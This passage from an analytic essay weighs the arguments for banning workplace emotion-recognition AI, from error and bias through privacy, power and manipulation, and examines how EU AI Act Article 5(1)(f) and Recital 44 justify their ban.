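
HireVue sells software that records job applicants answering set questions and groups them by predicted job performance. Its algorithms once analyzed facial movements such as smiles and furrowed brows. In 2019, EPIC filed a complaint with the US Federal Trade Commission. According to EPIC (2021), HireVue claimed that its tools could measure qualities including "psychological traits" and "emotional intelligence", and EPIC alleged in the complaint that the tools were unproven, invasive and prone to bias.

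HireVue stopped using facial analysis in March 2020 and announced this the following January, according to SHRM, an association of human resources professionals. Zuloaga (2021), HireVue's chief data scientist, wrote in *Industry leadership* that the company stopped because non-verbal data added little once the software could analyse what applicants said. Zuloaga told Kahn (2021), in *HireVue drops facial monitoring amid A.I. algorithm audit*, that non-verbal data contributed about 0.25 per cent of a model's predictive power in most cases, and only 4 per cent even for jobs with a lot of customer contact. HireVue's chief executive said that the added predictive power was not worth the public concern about bias.

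A fair test of the call centre's voice software would compare the full system with a version that lacks the bodily signal. HireVue had in effect made this comparison for its own system, and the result counted against facial analysis. But its models predicted job performance, so the figures do not show how well they read emotions. A smile may help a shop assistant do her job whatever she feels. HireVue also ran the comparison itself, after employers had already used the feature on applicants.

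With its announcement, HireVue published an outside audit, which concluded that its assessments "work as advertised with regard to fairness and bias issues". The auditors had examined one ready-made assessment for people early in their careers. In an article that Low (2021) reposted, a critic who had seen the audit objected that it did not cover the facial analysis that had drawn the complaints. The audit did find problems unrelated to faces. Applicants from minorities more often gave very short answers, which were hard for the system to score and which it disproportionately sent to human reviewers. The auditors also advised HireVue to check for bias against accents.

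### Workers who perform for the software

Some of the harm comes before any wrong decision, because workers who expect the software to misread them change how they behave. Roemmich, Schaub and Andalibi (*Emotion AI at Work*, 2023) interviewed 15 workers, six of whom knew their employers used such software. One customer-service worker described being prompted to smile more whenever the system rated her as not perky enough. The researchers concluded that the software enforces emotional labour, the work of displaying the feelings a job demands, such as smiling while upset.

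A larger survey had similar results. *Data Subjects’ Perspectives on Emotion Artificial Intelligence Use in the Workplace*, by Corvite, Roemmich and colleagues, analysed written answers from 395 American adults. About 32 per cent saw no benefit to themselves, even though the questionnaire had first presented potentially beneficial uses. Participants expected to conform to what the system required or to refuse it, for instance by quitting. One person with a mental health diagnosis, quoted in The Conversation, feared that an employer would decide they were "no longer a good fit" and dismiss them.

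In *Emotion AI will not fix the workplace* (Interactions, 2025), Nazanin Andalibi summarises two studies she worked on. In one, workers reported that trying to make an emotion AI system read them favourably made them anxious, distracted and worse at their jobs. In the other, 14 job seekers who had been through automated interviews worried about having to display emotions in ways that felt unnatural.

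The interview studies are too small to show how common these harms are, and most people in the survey were imagining the software rather than describing their experience of it. Not all of this harm is due to error, since a worker might also hide her feelings from a system that read them perfectly. These performances also make the software harder to test. If a vendor measures its error rates before workers know about the system, it is testing people who have no reason to fake their feelings. Once workers know, the software may most often flag those who are worst at sounding cheerful.

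### Human judges also misread people

A ban on the software leaves the judging to supervisors, who also make mistakes. Kahn makes this point about hiring, where the alternative to an algorithm is often an arbitrary interview. Practice does not obviously help, since one of the meta-analyses GAO reviewed found that people trained in fields such as law enforcement were no better at detecting lies than untrained people. Referral rates among the SPOT officers were also inconsistent, ranging from 0 to 26 per 160 hours of work. The airport where an officer worked explained more of the variation than experience or any other personal characteristic did.

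People share some of the software's biases. Rhue notes earlier findings that people see Black men as more physically threatening than white men of the same size. When researchers checked outsiders' labels against writers' own emotions, language models were more accurate than human annotators on most emotions. No published study seems to have made the comparison relevant to the call centre, which would test supervisors and voice software on the same calls against the workers' confidential reports.

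Even if the software were as accurate as a supervisor, it would produce many more false labels because it labels every call. In the earlier example, a supervisor with the software's error rate who sampled 200 of the 10,000 calls would wrongly label about 38 as angry, compared with the software's 1,900. Without the software, nobody would have judged most of those 1,900 calls.

However, the software's mistakes are easier to investigate. Rhue could run 400 portraits through the same program and compare the scores, while complaints about profiling at airports were hard to settle because nobody had kept the necessary records. An employer that replaces software with supervisors may have fewer errors but know less about who is harmed by them.

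### Testing as an alternative to a ban

Daniel Castro of the Center for Data Innovation, a technology policy think tank, argues in *Is Mona Lisa Happy?* that emotion recognition frequently works, though with many limitations. He says critics are inconsistent when they call it both ineffective and invasive. He opposes banning or otherwise restricting the technology and wants governments to have public laboratories, such as the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, assess the products independently. They could also hold open competitions that encourage vendors to share their results.

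Public testing would directly address the modest validity ground and give buyers better evidence than advertising. But Castro proposes no penalty for a bad result, so an employer could keep using a product that failed. SPOT also shows that the usefulness of a test depends heavily on who runs it and when. The TSA deployed the programme before validating it, and the department's own study then reported a success that an outside audit did not support.

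Some claims are much easier to test than others. GAO found that the TSA had data on the effectiveness of its explosives-detection dogs but none for behaviour detection. A tester can hide explosives in a suitcase to see whether a dog finds them, but cannot give a passenger a hostile intention to see whether an officer detects it. A vendor can at least test emotion software against what workers confidentially report feeling, but it would also have to give separate error rates for different groups and repeat the tests once people had adapted to the system.

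Andalibi proposes a stricter version, modelled on the US Food and Drug Administration's approval of medicines, in which developers would have to provide audits before deployment. In practice, this would ban a system until its vendor supplied the evidence. It fits the findings on error better than either Castro's proposal or a permanent ban, at least for decisions about pay, hiring or discipline. Publishing the error rates might be enough when the system is used to choose which calls to replay.

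Error alone could justify a permanent ban only where no developer could make mistakes rare enough, as is probably the case for inferences from isolated facial movements. Bias is a stronger reason for a ban when it is harder to reduce. The two products Rhue tested had different biases, and one treated broad smiles equally across races, which suggests that developers can reduce racial gaps if someone measures them. Bias against disabled and neurodivergent people, whom EPIC says these systems tend to label as suspicious, would be harder to reduce. Two people with the same diagnosis may express themselves quite differently, so good average accuracy for the group would not protect either of them.

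Workers would still have trouble contesting labels even if the system were more accurate. If nine flags in ten were right, the worker wrongly flagged by the tenth would have no way to prove the error, and the system's good record would make her denial less believable. The law could let her own account override the label, but an employer could not dock pay based on a label the worker could cancel, so the rule would work much like a ban on using labels for that purpose.

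## Harm from accurate inferences

In 2023 Castro accused critics of emotion recognition of contradicting themselves by sometimes calling the technology shockingly invasive and at other times calling it snake oil. He argued that a system that cannot detect what people feel cannot violate their privacy. Many critics do make both complaints at once. For example, the Institute for the Future of Work's *When machines misread our feelings* (2025), which discusses mood detection in call centres, has a subtitle about the threat to "emotion privacy".

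Castro assumes that a system either works or doesn't, but a real detector is right about some workers and wrong about others. He says that the technology frequently works, so he cannot dismiss the privacy complaint by saying that the technology fails. He also assumes that only a correct inference can invade privacy. Philosophers disagree about that, and most of their debate is not about AI.

### Whether a false inference can invade privacy

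Some accounts hold that people lose privacy when others learn facts about them. Matheson (2007), in *Unknowableness and Informational Privacy*, argues that informational privacy depends only on other people's ignorance of personal facts. Blaauw (2013), in *The Epistemic Account of Privacy*, agrees that only truths can be private, but thinks that someone can lose privacy to a person who believes the truth without knowing it. In one example, a compulsive liar happens to tell John the truth about Bill's secret. John doesn't know the secret, since his source usually lies, but Bill still loses a little privacy. Bill would have lost none if John had simply made a lucky guess. Don Fallis, who suggested the example, distinguishes the two cases by causation. Blaauw quotes him as saying that people lose privacy about a fact when that fact is connected in the right way with someone else's believing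 it.

An unreliable detector can invade privacy on some calls, even though nobody should rely on it. Suppose a worker was angry and the software flagged her call, but only one flag in six is right. On Matheson's account, her supervisor does not know that she was angry, so she keeps her privacy. On Blaauw's, she has probably lost a little. On Fallis's, it depends on why the software flagged the call. She lost privacy if her anger made her raise her voice and that triggered the flag, but not if she was shouting because of a bad line and happened to be angry.

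All three accounts support Castro's conclusion about false flags. Blaauw imagines a man who wrongly believes that his father is a convicted murderer and tells nobody. The man thinks he is keeping something private, but there is nothing to keep private because his belief is false. Blaauw accepts that spreading lies about people can harm them, but counts this as harm to their public identity.

Other philosophers define privacy as control over information about oneself. Schneider (2025), in *Can privacy be diminished by falsehoods?*, points out that such accounts treat two similar mistakes differently. An intruder who misunderstands a neighbour's accurate letter because his German is poor has still taken control of true information, while an intruder who reads a false letter has not. The call centre's false flag begins like the misunderstood letter, because the software misreads a recording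 of the worker's voice, which is true information about her. Once the label is in her file, a manager who sees only the file is more like the reader of the false letter.

On the broadest accounts of privacy, even a false inference can reduce a person's privacy. Ruth Gavison held that people always lose some privacy when they become the subject of attention. Le Morvan's *Privacy, Secrecy, Fact, and Falsehood* (2015) defends a "propositional privacy" that covers personal falsehoods as well as facts. On either view, the wrongly flagged worker loses privacy. Schneider objects that Le Morvan's version is too broad to explain why anything is wrong, since merely wondering whether a colleague has cancer would reduce the colleague's privacy.

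Schneider's position lies between these. Suppose an employer opens a worker's medical letter and reads that she has Covid-19, but the test result was a false positive. If only truths can be private, the employer has only attempted to invade her privacy about her illness. Likewise, someone who hacked into hundreds of medical records would fully violate the privacy of only those patients whose diagnoses were correct. Schneider finds this odd and suggests counting false beliefs too, if the intruder has good reason to hold them, because they can expose people to the same treatment as true ones. Discrimination law can similarly protect people who are wrongly believed to belong to a religious minority. On this view, a false flag is a clearer invasion of privacy when the detector is usually right, so making the software more accurate would reduce the number of workers falsely flagged but strengthen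 the complaint of each one who was.

A false label can also reduce someone's privacy indirectly, by pressuring them to reveal private facts to correct it. Schneider cites an example from Carissa Véliz, in which a woman facing false rumours about her sex life feels compelled to reveal that she is celibate. A worker whom the software wrongly labels as angry may have to tell her supervisor that she speaks loudly because she is losing her hearing.

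Castro's assumption is therefore defensible for the false label alone, if only truths can be private. It doesn't cover the recording or what the worker has to disclose to defend herself. Even where he is right, she has still lost the pay, and her only mistake is calling her complaint one about privacy.

### Error now and exposure later

Critics can also make the conditional argument that these systems harm people by mistake while they are inaccurate, and will harm people by exposing them if they become accurate. These claims are consistent because the critic never calls the same inference both wrong and right. Uguz (2025) makes this argument in *How AI-Powered Emotional Surveillance Can Threaten Personal Autonomy and Democracy*, noting that the systems are not always accurate or free from bias, but that fixing this would not necessarily make them less frightening.

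The claim about exposure still needs its own argument, because counting flags doesn't support it. In the earlier example, replacing the call centre's first detector with the better one adds 125 correct flags per 10,000 calls and removes 1,425 false ones. If each kind of flag does a fixed amount of harm, the better detector does more harm overall only if exposing an angry worker is more than 11.4 times as bad as wrongly accusing a calm one (1,425 ÷ 125). Few people would accept that ratio. Anyone who thinks that accuracy itself counts against these systems must therefore be worried about something this count leaves out.

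### Apologies, reassurance and polite smiles

*Technosocial risks of 'ideal' emotion recognition technologies* (Prégent, 2026) argues that emotion recognition could do harm even if it were accurate. Prégent defines an "ideal" system as one that combines signals from the face, voice, behaviour and body, works in real time, adjusts to individuals and cultures, and is accurate enough for people to trust it widely. In the thesis that includes this work, Prégent sets aside bias and unreliability to isolate the harms that would remain. Prégent thinks companies that sell emotion recognition misunderstand what emotional expressions are for when they claim, as they often do, that the technology makes people more transparent and honest with one another.

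Some expressions are involuntary, but people also make expressions on purpose. A mother's smile can encourage a toddler to take a few more steps, whether or not she feels happy. Deliberate expressions work because other people can read them well enough to respond, but cannot see everything behind them. Observers have to interpret what they see, and can ask questions and change their minds. Prégent calls this "epistemic friction" and argues that some valuable practices depend on it.

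The main example is an apology by a man who has wronged a friend and wants to put things right. He is still irritated, but he accepts that he was wrong and means to get over the irritation. He lowers his eyes and softens his voice. Normally the friend would take this as an acknowledgement of the wrong and a commitment to behave differently, and the friendship could recover. If an ideal system shows the friend the label "irritation" while the man is speaking, the label is correct, but the friend may think the apology is an act, in which case it fails. Prégent considers the man sincere, because sincerity in an apology depends mainly on whether he stands by it over time, not on what he feels as he apologizes.

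Similarly, a frightened doctor can calm a patient with a steady voice, and a polite smile can stop a small annoyance from becoming a quarrel. People also say they forgive someone before their resentment has gone, partly to commit themselves to forgiving. In each case, revealing the underlying feeling would undercut what the person is trying to do.

The weak point is the friend's reaction. The system correctly inferred that the man was irritated, but the friend wrongly concluded that he was insincere. That conclusion doesn't follow on Prégent's account of sincerity, so the harm comes from the friend's mistaken inference. A friend who understood this could accept the apology, and might even value it more for the effort behind it.

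Prégent considers the related objection that social norms would adapt, as they have to other technologies, but replies that the new practices would not serve the same purpose, because people would lose "the possibility of taking responsibility for a stance" before their feelings matched it. That would be true if everyone treated the system's output as final. Whether they would is an empirical question, and the psychological research behind the argument mostly concerns how people respond to one another's expressions, not to a machine's reading of them.

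The prediction is more plausible for institutions and public life than for friends. In an example from Prégent's thesis, a minister apologises on television after someone kills a teenager with a knife. Viewers point their phones at the screen, the apps display "remorse (10%)", and commentators discuss the score instead of the minister's reasons. But the minister is apologising on behalf of a government, and nobody needs her to feel personal remorse. Prégent compares her to people such as funeral workers and police officers, who speak to so many bereaved families that they cannot feel every loss. The families don't seem to lose anything if the speaker delivers the words well.

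A call-centre worker who apologises to callers all day is in much the same position. Her apologies would still work on the callers, because the software reports to her supervisor, not to them. But her employer could hold an accurate label against her even if she hid her anger from every caller.

Accurate systems would also take away a defence that workers have now, which is to fool a poor system by acting cheerful. Uguz describes a trial in which thousands of schoolchildren in China wore headbands meant to detect inattention, which gave them a reason at least to pretend to be attentive. Pretending would not work on an ideal system, so a worker would have to feel cheerful to satisfy it, and most employers do not pay for that.

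### Regulating by social function

Regulators usually treat better accuracy as a reason to allow a system. Prégent proposes a "function-first" approach, in which regulators would ask whether a use of the system undermines what emotional expressions do for people. Greater accuracy could then be a reason to restrict that use.

The proposal has three principles. The first is that people should keep reasonable control over how others interpret their expressions, so regulators should limit real-time analysis in personal dealings and in roles such as teaching. Prégent defines this control as a limit on how much authority an interpretation carries in a decision, because consent to data collection means little where one side has most of the power. The second is that when an expression is part of an act such as apologising or calming a dispute, the act should count for more than the feeling behind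 it. This could justify limits on how organisations use emotional data. The third is that nobody should be penalised because their feelings don't match the attitude they express, so emotional data should stay out of performance reviews, disciplinary procedures and judgements of trustworthiness.

The last principle is by far the easiest to apply. It would forbid the call centre from using the labels in performance ratings, however good the software became. The others require regulators to make a difficult judgement, because expressions serve some social purpose in almost every human encounter. Prégent would ask whether that purpose is essential or incidental to the practice, and suggests that it is incidental in airport security, since passengers and officers are not there to share their feelings. That seems roughly right, although courtesy on both sides does a good deal to keep a security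 queue calm.

### The privacy of emotions and everyday mind-reading

A more familiar argument concerns the individual. Prégent counts the philosophers Leonhard Menges and Eva Weber-Guskar among those who defend special protection for the privacy of emotions. The argument draws on the old liberal idea that people need time away from constant scrutiny to develop and to run their own lives. Prégent presents the argument about social functions as an addition to this one.

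Menges's general theory of privacy helps explain why emotions might deserve protection. As Prégent describes it, other people should not spread personal information about someone unless doing so expresses that person's "deep self", the fairly stable set of things they care about for their own sake. Feelings often conflict with what people care about. In one of Prégent's examples, Alfred wears glasses and a watch that track his stress. At dinner, his phone displays "arousal spike (87%)" while a friend's spouse is speaking, and two other guests see it. Alfred has done nothing wrong and may never have acted on the desire, but his friends now have to decide how to interpret it.

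Prégent thinks Menges's theory misses some cases. In one example, Marie, a senior surgeon in a custody dispute, arrives at work and a hospital monitor announces in front of her colleagues that she is "not emotionally ready to proceed" and suspends her authority to sign orders for surgery. Marie cares deeply about her patients' safety, so the disclosure arguably expresses her deep self, and the theory would allow it even though she can no longer keep her private life out of the operating theatre.

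This objection is not decisive. Employers usually want to know something beyond the emotion, so the validity ground applies even to an ideal emotion detector. If the monitor really showed that a patient was in danger, most people would want the hospital to know. But a distressed surgeon may operate perfectly well, so software that detects distress without error could still be a poor test of fitness to operate. Prégent proposes a confidential check, unless the hospital can show that only a visible alert would keep patients safe.

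People read one another's feelings all the time, and anyone who argues from privacy has to account for this. Marie's colleagues might have noticed that she was tense, and nobody would say that they had violated her rights. The philosopher Jesper Ryberg asked how surveillance cameras differ from a person watching the street from a window, and later made the same point about technologies that read brain activity. Prégent replies that small improvements can add up to a different practice, as they did when mobile phones became general-purpose computers. An ideal system's readings would be continuous and one-sided, unlike human readings, which are partial and open to correction. But Prégent assumes that fully functional systems are by definition a different practice, and Ryberg would dispute that.

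A more concrete difference is that people who notice an awkward feeling can pretend they haven't, and much of tact consists of this. Alfred's friends might have overlooked a blush, but it is hard to overlook a notification that others at the table have seen too. It also matters who is watching. Annabelle Lever and Benjamin Goold replied to Ryberg that a state which runs cameras has coercive power and can keep records, unlike the person at the window. Ryberg was not persuaded that this made the cameras a wrong against anyone's *privacy*. He may be right, but a legislator considering a ban only needs to know whether the cameras wrong people at all.

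### Employers' power and workers' consent

The reply about power is especially strong in the workplace. An employer sets a worker's pay and shifts and can dismiss her. With an accurate system, the employer would also know whether she resents the new rota and how frightened she is of losing her job. A manager who knows she is frightened has less reason to offer her a raise, and she gets no readings of the manager's feelings. Inaccurate software would help little in this bargaining, so the harm here grows with accuracy.

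A rule against inferring workers' mental states is easier to enforce than a rule against misusing the inferences, because misuse is hard to prove. A manager who knows that a worker resents him can pass her over for promotion and give another reason, and she will probably never find out. One could argue for forbidding only the misuse, since employers already hold bank details and some medical information, and the law restricts what they do with it. But an employer needs bank details to pay people, and it can run a call centre without knowing who is secretly resentful.

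A worker who gives informed consent to monitoring has arguably given up her complaint, but Prégent argues that consent suits particular disclosures on particular occasions, and that continuous monitoring removes the ability to choose among them. Marie may agree to be monitored as a surgeon, but the system cannot avoid also monitoring her as a parent in a custody dispute. Prégent allows that consent may be enough for a traveller who accepts a short scan in return for faster screening, since that scan is much more limited.

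Prégent also holds that Alfred's consent cannot by itself legitimise his own devices, because they take away his general ability to manage what others see. This seems too strong. The suggested remedy is private feedback that he deliberately looks up, which would leave him as closely monitored as before. The problem at dinner was that other people saw the result.

At work, one person's consent to monitoring can put pressure on everyone else. Suppose the calmest workers volunteer because it will make them look good. The employer then has some reason to suspect those who declined, so the next calmest volunteer too, and eventually refusing looks like admitting to a bad temper. A more accurate system increases this pressure because a good result is more convincing. A ban prevents the pressure, but it also stops a worker from using an accurate reading to clear herself when a caller falsely accuses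 her of losing her temper.

The argument from power also partly explains why a call centre might track its customers' anger but not its workers'. Most callers can hang up or take their business elsewhere, and the company doesn't set their wages. The explanation is weaker for a borrower who has fallen behind and is pleading with the only lender who can give her more time.

### Manipulation

Accurate knowledge of feelings could also help people manipulate one another. Uguz argues that emotions reveal a person's opinions and weaknesses, and that others could use these to pressure the person into thinking or acting in a certain way. As a legal remedy, Hartzog and Richards (2025) propose in *A Duty of Loyalty for Emotion Data* that organisations that receive emotion data should have a duty not to use it, or design their technology, in ways that conflict with the best interests of the people who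 trust them. Hartzog and Richards define emotion data as data "purporting to represent" someone's state, so the duty would cover wrong inferences as well as right ones.

The measured effects of personalised persuasion are small so far, but a company that knew when a customer was lonely or desperate might be more persuasive.

Still, the duty of loyalty usefully separates good uses of an accurate inference from bad ones. A chatbot that detected a user's despair and mentioned a helpline would satisfy the duty. One that detected loneliness and used it to sell a subscription probably would not, although the seller might argue that the subscription helps lonely people. The duty fits employers less well, because an employer and a worker have opposed interests when they bargain over her pay, so the employer cannot be wholly loyal to her.

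### Who would benefit from accurate inference

Castro says the people who could gain from emotion recognition include blind and partially sighted people and those who have difficulty identifying emotions, whom he puts at an estimated 10 per cent of the population. He also argues that digital services will need to adapt to how people seem to feel, as teachers, shop assistants and others do.

An ideal system would tell a blind person both that a friend is smiling and that the friend is irritated, which the sighted people at the table don't know. The benefit Castro describes mostly requires a description of the visible expression, and that description wouldn't reveal the irritation the friend is politely hiding. His figure of 10 per cent matches common estimates for alexithymia, a difficulty in identifying one's own feelings. If he means that condition, people with it would gain most from a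 device that reported their feelings only to them.

Clinical uses are harder to dismiss, because the hidden state is often what matters there. Prégent gives the example of residential dementia care, where a system might detect rising distress in people who can no longer reliably say that they are frightened or in pain. Staff could then comfort or treat them sooner. Unlike in the apology example, the system would not override what people express, because these residents have partly lost the ability to express how they feel. Tracking a patient's depression over time is similar if the patient wants treatment and only the people treating her see the results. Accuracy is plainly good in both cases, and a false reading could leave someone's pain untreated.

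Prégent also concedes that reading hidden feelings might protect people from those who pretend to care about them in order to exploit them. That benefit is real, but it is hard to get without also exposing the feelings of everyone who is merely being polite.

### What each argument would forbid

A ban everywhere would be justified only if accurate inference did serious harm no matter who learned the result or what their relationship to the person was. The clinical cases are strong evidence against this. Prégent's argument comes closest to supporting such a ban, because if people got used to checking one another's feelings with devices, apologies might become harder even for those who never used one. But this depends on an untested prediction about how people would treat the readings, and Prégent does not ask for a ban everywhere. The argument is a good reason to keep emotional readings out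 of formal evaluations and some reason to keep them out of live conversation.

The argument from the privacy of emotions gives each person a say over their own feelings, including, in most settings, the choice to share them. It supports rules against secretly reading people's emotions and against passing the results on. Under these rules, Alfred could keep his watch as long as it stayed silent at dinner. The argument from manipulation supports rules about misuse, such as the duty of loyalty, and these would apply to shops and chatbots as well as employers.

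Only the argument from power supports banning the inference itself, even when the person consents. It applies where one party controls something a person cannot easily do without, and can gain at that person's expense by knowing what they feel. This is true of the call centre but not of most medical care, because doctors have a duty to use their power over patients for the patients' benefit. The argument also has some force at a border, where a traveller can hardly refuse, although a government can claim a public interest in detecting danger and an employer deciding a bonus cannot.

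## The reasons written into European and Californian law

The EU's AI Act bans emotion inference at work and in education, where an employer or a school can decide what happens to the person it analyses, but the Act's official explanation begins with doubts about the science. California's new law includes no explanation. Identifying the ground each law depends on requires comparing the reasons lawmakers gave with what they banned.

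### Article 5(1)(f), element by element

The EU ban, Article 5(1)(f) of the Act, forbids selling, putting into service or using an AI system "to infer emotions of a natural person" at work or in an educational institution, except for medical or safety reasons. It binds both the call centre and the vendor of its software. The *Commission Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence practices established by Regulation (EU) 2024/1689* (2025) explain how the European Commission interprets each element of the ban. The guidelines are not binding, and only the Court of Justice of the European Union can settle what the Act means.

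The Commission reads "emotions" broadly enough to include boredom and anxiety. The Act excludes physical states such as pain and fatigue, so an airline may still use software that detects a pilot falling asleep. In *Red Lines under EU AI Act*, the Future of Privacy Forum, a Washington think tank, points out that physical states and emotions are hard to separate because tiredness can produce expressions that look like emotions. The Act also leaves open whether a mood counts as an emotion. MetLife's coffee cup is hard to classify because its vendor could say that the software detects only tiredness.

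"Workplace" covers home offices and vehicles, and it extends to volunteers and, in the Commission's view, job applicants. "Education" covers every level from school to vocational training, as well as admissions. A person may use an emotion-reading app to learn a language at home, but a school may not require its students to use the same app.

Article 3(39) defines an emotion recognition system as one that identifies or infers emotions or intentions from biometric data. The ban in Article 5(1)(f) does not use that term or state a limit to biometric data, but the Commission applies the same limit "for consistency reasons". The Commission counts data from a person's face, voice, gait, heartbeat or typing rhythm as biometric, even if the data cannot identify anyone.

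The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, defines biometric data more narrowly, requiring that it allow or confirm a person's unique identification. The Future of Privacy Forum objects that, under Recital 14 of the AI Act, the term should be interpreted in the light of the GDPR. If a court agreed, a call centre could argue that the loudness and pace of a voice do not identify anyone, and the ban might not cover its software.

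The Commission reads both exceptions narrowly. Therapeutic uses must involve medical devices with a CE mark, which shows that a product meets EU requirements. Employers may also use emotion recognition to assist autistic workers or make work accessible to blind or deaf people, but not to look for burnout or depression among their staff. "Safety" means protecting life and health, so preventing theft does not qualify. An employer may monitor the stress of someone who handles dangerous chemicals, if strictly necessary, but may not use the readings to judge the person's work.

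### Whether the ban covers intentions

According to the Future of Privacy Forum, the ban seems to leave out intentions, because Article 5(1)(f) mentions only emotions while Article 3(39) mentions "emotions or intentions". Its example of an intention at work is an employee's plan to resign, which software might infer from her face during video calls. The Commission and the Dutch data protection authority read the ban as covering both emotions and intentions.

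The Commission's reading is at least consistent, because it takes both the limit to biometric data and the inclusion of intentions from the definition in Article 3(39). Accepting the limit but rejecting the inclusion of intentions would apply only part of the definition. If a court ignored the definition altogether, the ban would cover inferences from written text but not inferences about intentions.

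In *Teaching without emotions*, Kupiec writes that the article explicitly covers intentions, but the article's text does not mention them. Kupiec would apply the ban to exam software that infers from eye movements that a student means to cheat. The Commission allows schools to track students' eyes for signs of unauthorised material if the software infers no emotion.

This dispute matters a good deal if the ban exists to limit employers' power. Employers who know that a worker is about to resign can plan around her, but they may gain little from knowing that she is irritated.

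### From the 2021 opinion to Recital 44

The *EDPB-EDPS Joint Opinion 5/2021* (2021) responded to the first draft of the Act in June 2021. It came from the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the national data protection authorities, and the European Data Protection Supervisor, which oversees the EU's own institutions. The opinion called using AI to infer emotions "highly undesirable" and recommended prohibiting it everywhere, with exceptions for well-specified purposes such as health and research.

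The two bodies gave no separate reason in that paragraph, but both grounds appear elsewhere in the opinion. They wanted to ban intrusive systems that affect human dignity. They also wanted to ban AI "whose scientific validity is not proven" or which conflicts directly with the EU's essential values, and gave the polygraph as an example. Because the two criteria are joined by "or", unproven validity is a sufficient reason for a ban.

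In June 2023 the European Parliament voted for a ban that covered policing and border control as well as work and education. Its draft explanation contained the scientific criticisms that are now in the Act. During negotiations with national governments, policing and border control were removed from the ban, but most of the scientific passage stayed. This helps explain why the reasons in the final law are broader than the ban they are supposed to justify.

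Those reasons are in Recital 44, one of the numbered explanations that precede the Act's articles. The legislators express "serious concerns about the scientific basis" of these systems, because people express emotions differently across cultures and situations, and the same person may express them differently at different times. They also cite limited reliability, lack of specificity and limited generalisability, which are criteria from the 2019 review by Barrett and colleagues. This is the modest validity ground, since the legislators don't claim that such systems could never work.

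The next sentence begins with "Therefore" and introduces two harms, discriminatory outcomes and intrusion on people's rights and freedoms. The discrimination does follow, at least in part, from the scientific problems, because software that misreads some groups more than others will treat those groups worse. But the scientific problems do not explain the intrusion, since unreliable software is no more intrusive than reliable software and may be less so.

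The legislators' last reason is that the imbalance of power at work and in education, combined with the intrusiveness of the systems, could lead to detrimental or unfavourable treatment of individuals or whole groups. The Commission says this imbalance is why the ban covers only those two settings.

### Which reasons explain the exemptions

If the inferences are invalid, the medical exemption looks strange, because a false reading could leave a patient without treatment. Validity can explain part of the exemption, since a manufacturer must have clinical evidence for a medical device before it applies the CE mark, and ordinary call-centre software has not passed that kind of test. But validity cannot explain why an employer is not allowed to screen its staff for depression even with an accurate system. The obvious difference is that a doctor would use the result to treat the worker, while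 her employer could use it to dismiss her.

Training is an even clearer case. In the Commission's view, the call centre may analyse a worker's emotions to help her practise, provided that human resources staff never see the results and the results don't affect her assessment, promotion or position. The software is as accurate in training as it would be in a performance review, but under these conditions nobody can use its results against her.

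Unequal power does not explain why the Act lets police and border guards use emotion recognition. The Act classifies emotion recognition outside work and education as high-risk, so it is legal if the provider and the user meet requirements such as risk management and human oversight. Yet a scowl is no better evidence of hostility at passport control than in an office, and a border guard can do more to a traveller than most employers can do to a worker. The high-risk list even includes the polygraph, which the data protection bodies had given as their example of unproven technology.

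A government could defend the difference by citing the public interest in security. That interest might justify accepting more errors, but it does not make errors less likely, and SPOT produced little evidence that behaviour detection improved security. Sharma's explanation, political compromise, is more convincing than any of the reasons in Recital 44.

The Commission excludes emotion inference from the ban when it does not use biometric data, although the source of the data should matter little if the harm is exposing people's feelings. The call centre therefore may not infer a worker's anger from the pitch of her voice or the rhythm of her typing, but it may do so from a transcript of the same call without breaching the ban. The ban also does not cover software that reads her messages to colleagues, in which she may have said far more about her feelings than her voice would reveal.

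The Commission excludes text-based systems in general terms, although the example it gives, software that analyses the tone of an article, is harmless. The validity ground explains this exclusion better than the harm ground does, because the research behind Recital 44 mostly concerned faces, voices and bodies, and a person's own words are often better evidence of what she feels. That is a reason to test text-based systems separately, but it doesn't show that they work.

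The EU's Platform Work Directive, which applies from December 2026, partly fills the gap. It forbids companies such as ride-hailing and delivery platforms from using automated monitoring or decision systems to process personal data about workers' emotional or psychological state. The ban is not limited to biometric data. A courier who works through an app will therefore have a protection that Article 5(1)(f) does not give a call-centre worker.

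### Whether the ban would lose its basis

Kupiec, a data protection lawyer and researcher in Poland, discusses unnamed critics who think the EU based its ban too narrowly on the weakness of the science. They argue that the reason for the ban could disappear once developers fix the technical flaws, leaving a loophole.

Kupiec disagrees, arguing that the main reason for the ban is the structural imbalance of power between institutions and individuals. In this account, an institution that uses emotions to manage people gains a form of surveillance that those people can hardly see or contest. Kupiec writes, "Even the most accurate systems would not change this," and also points out that the Act never defines how accurate emotion recognition would have to be.

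Kupiec's account, which identifies unequal power as the main reason for the ban, fits the article well. A ban designed around accuracy would probably exempt systems that pass an accuracy test, and this one does not. Kupiec's account would also explain the article's treatment of training and why a call centre is free to track its customers. The Future of Privacy Forum also identifies unequal power as the main reason.

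But this account fits the recital much less well. The legislators put the science first and presented the harms as consequences of it, so the emphasis the critics complain about is there in the text. Unequal power also cannot explain the ban on its own. Employers have the same power over workers when they count keystrokes or time toilet breaks, and Article 5(1)(f) forbids neither. Something about emotions has to justify the difference, and in the recital it is the "intrusive nature" of the systems, which the legislators never explain.

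The critics are therefore right about how the EU defended the ban, but a better defence is available, as Kupiec argues. The arguments about accurate inference provide much of what the recital lacks, especially the point that an employer can run a call centre without knowing who is secretly resentful.

### What a recital can do

The loophole critics describe would open only if lawmakers were persuaded to change the law. *The 47 recitals of the Digital Omnibus on AI* explains that recitals do not bind anyone by themselves, although authorities and courts read the articles in their light. The Court of Justice has long held that nobody can rely on a recital to depart from the wording of an article. Even if a vendor proved that its software detected anger perfectly, Article 5(1)(f) would still forbid a call centre to use it on its staff.

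The vendor could argue in court that the ban had become disproportionate. Recital 44 would support that argument, because the legislators' first reason would no longer apply to the product, but the vendor would still have to answer their reasons about intrusion and power. Its other option would be to ask for a change in the law. Article 112 of the Act, as adopted in 2024, requires the Commission to assess once a year whether the list of bans needs amending and to report to the European Parliament and the Council, which represents national governments. The Commission can add to the list of high-risk uses by itself, but only Parliament and the Council can add or remove a ban.

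They have already used that power once. The Digital Omnibus on AI, a package of amendments published in July 2026, added bans on AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or intimate images of identifiable people without their consent. According to the law firm Cooley (2026), the new bans apply from 2 December 2026 and the existing ones remain in force unchanged.

The package delayed protections for people whom the emotion ban does not cover. The duties for most high-risk systems, including emotion recognition outside work and education, were due to start in August 2026 and will now start in December 2027. For systems intended for public authorities, Cooley gives a date of August 2030. The Act's transparency duties started in August 2026, so a call centre that tracks its customers' anger has to tell them, but it does not yet have to meet the high-risk requirements.

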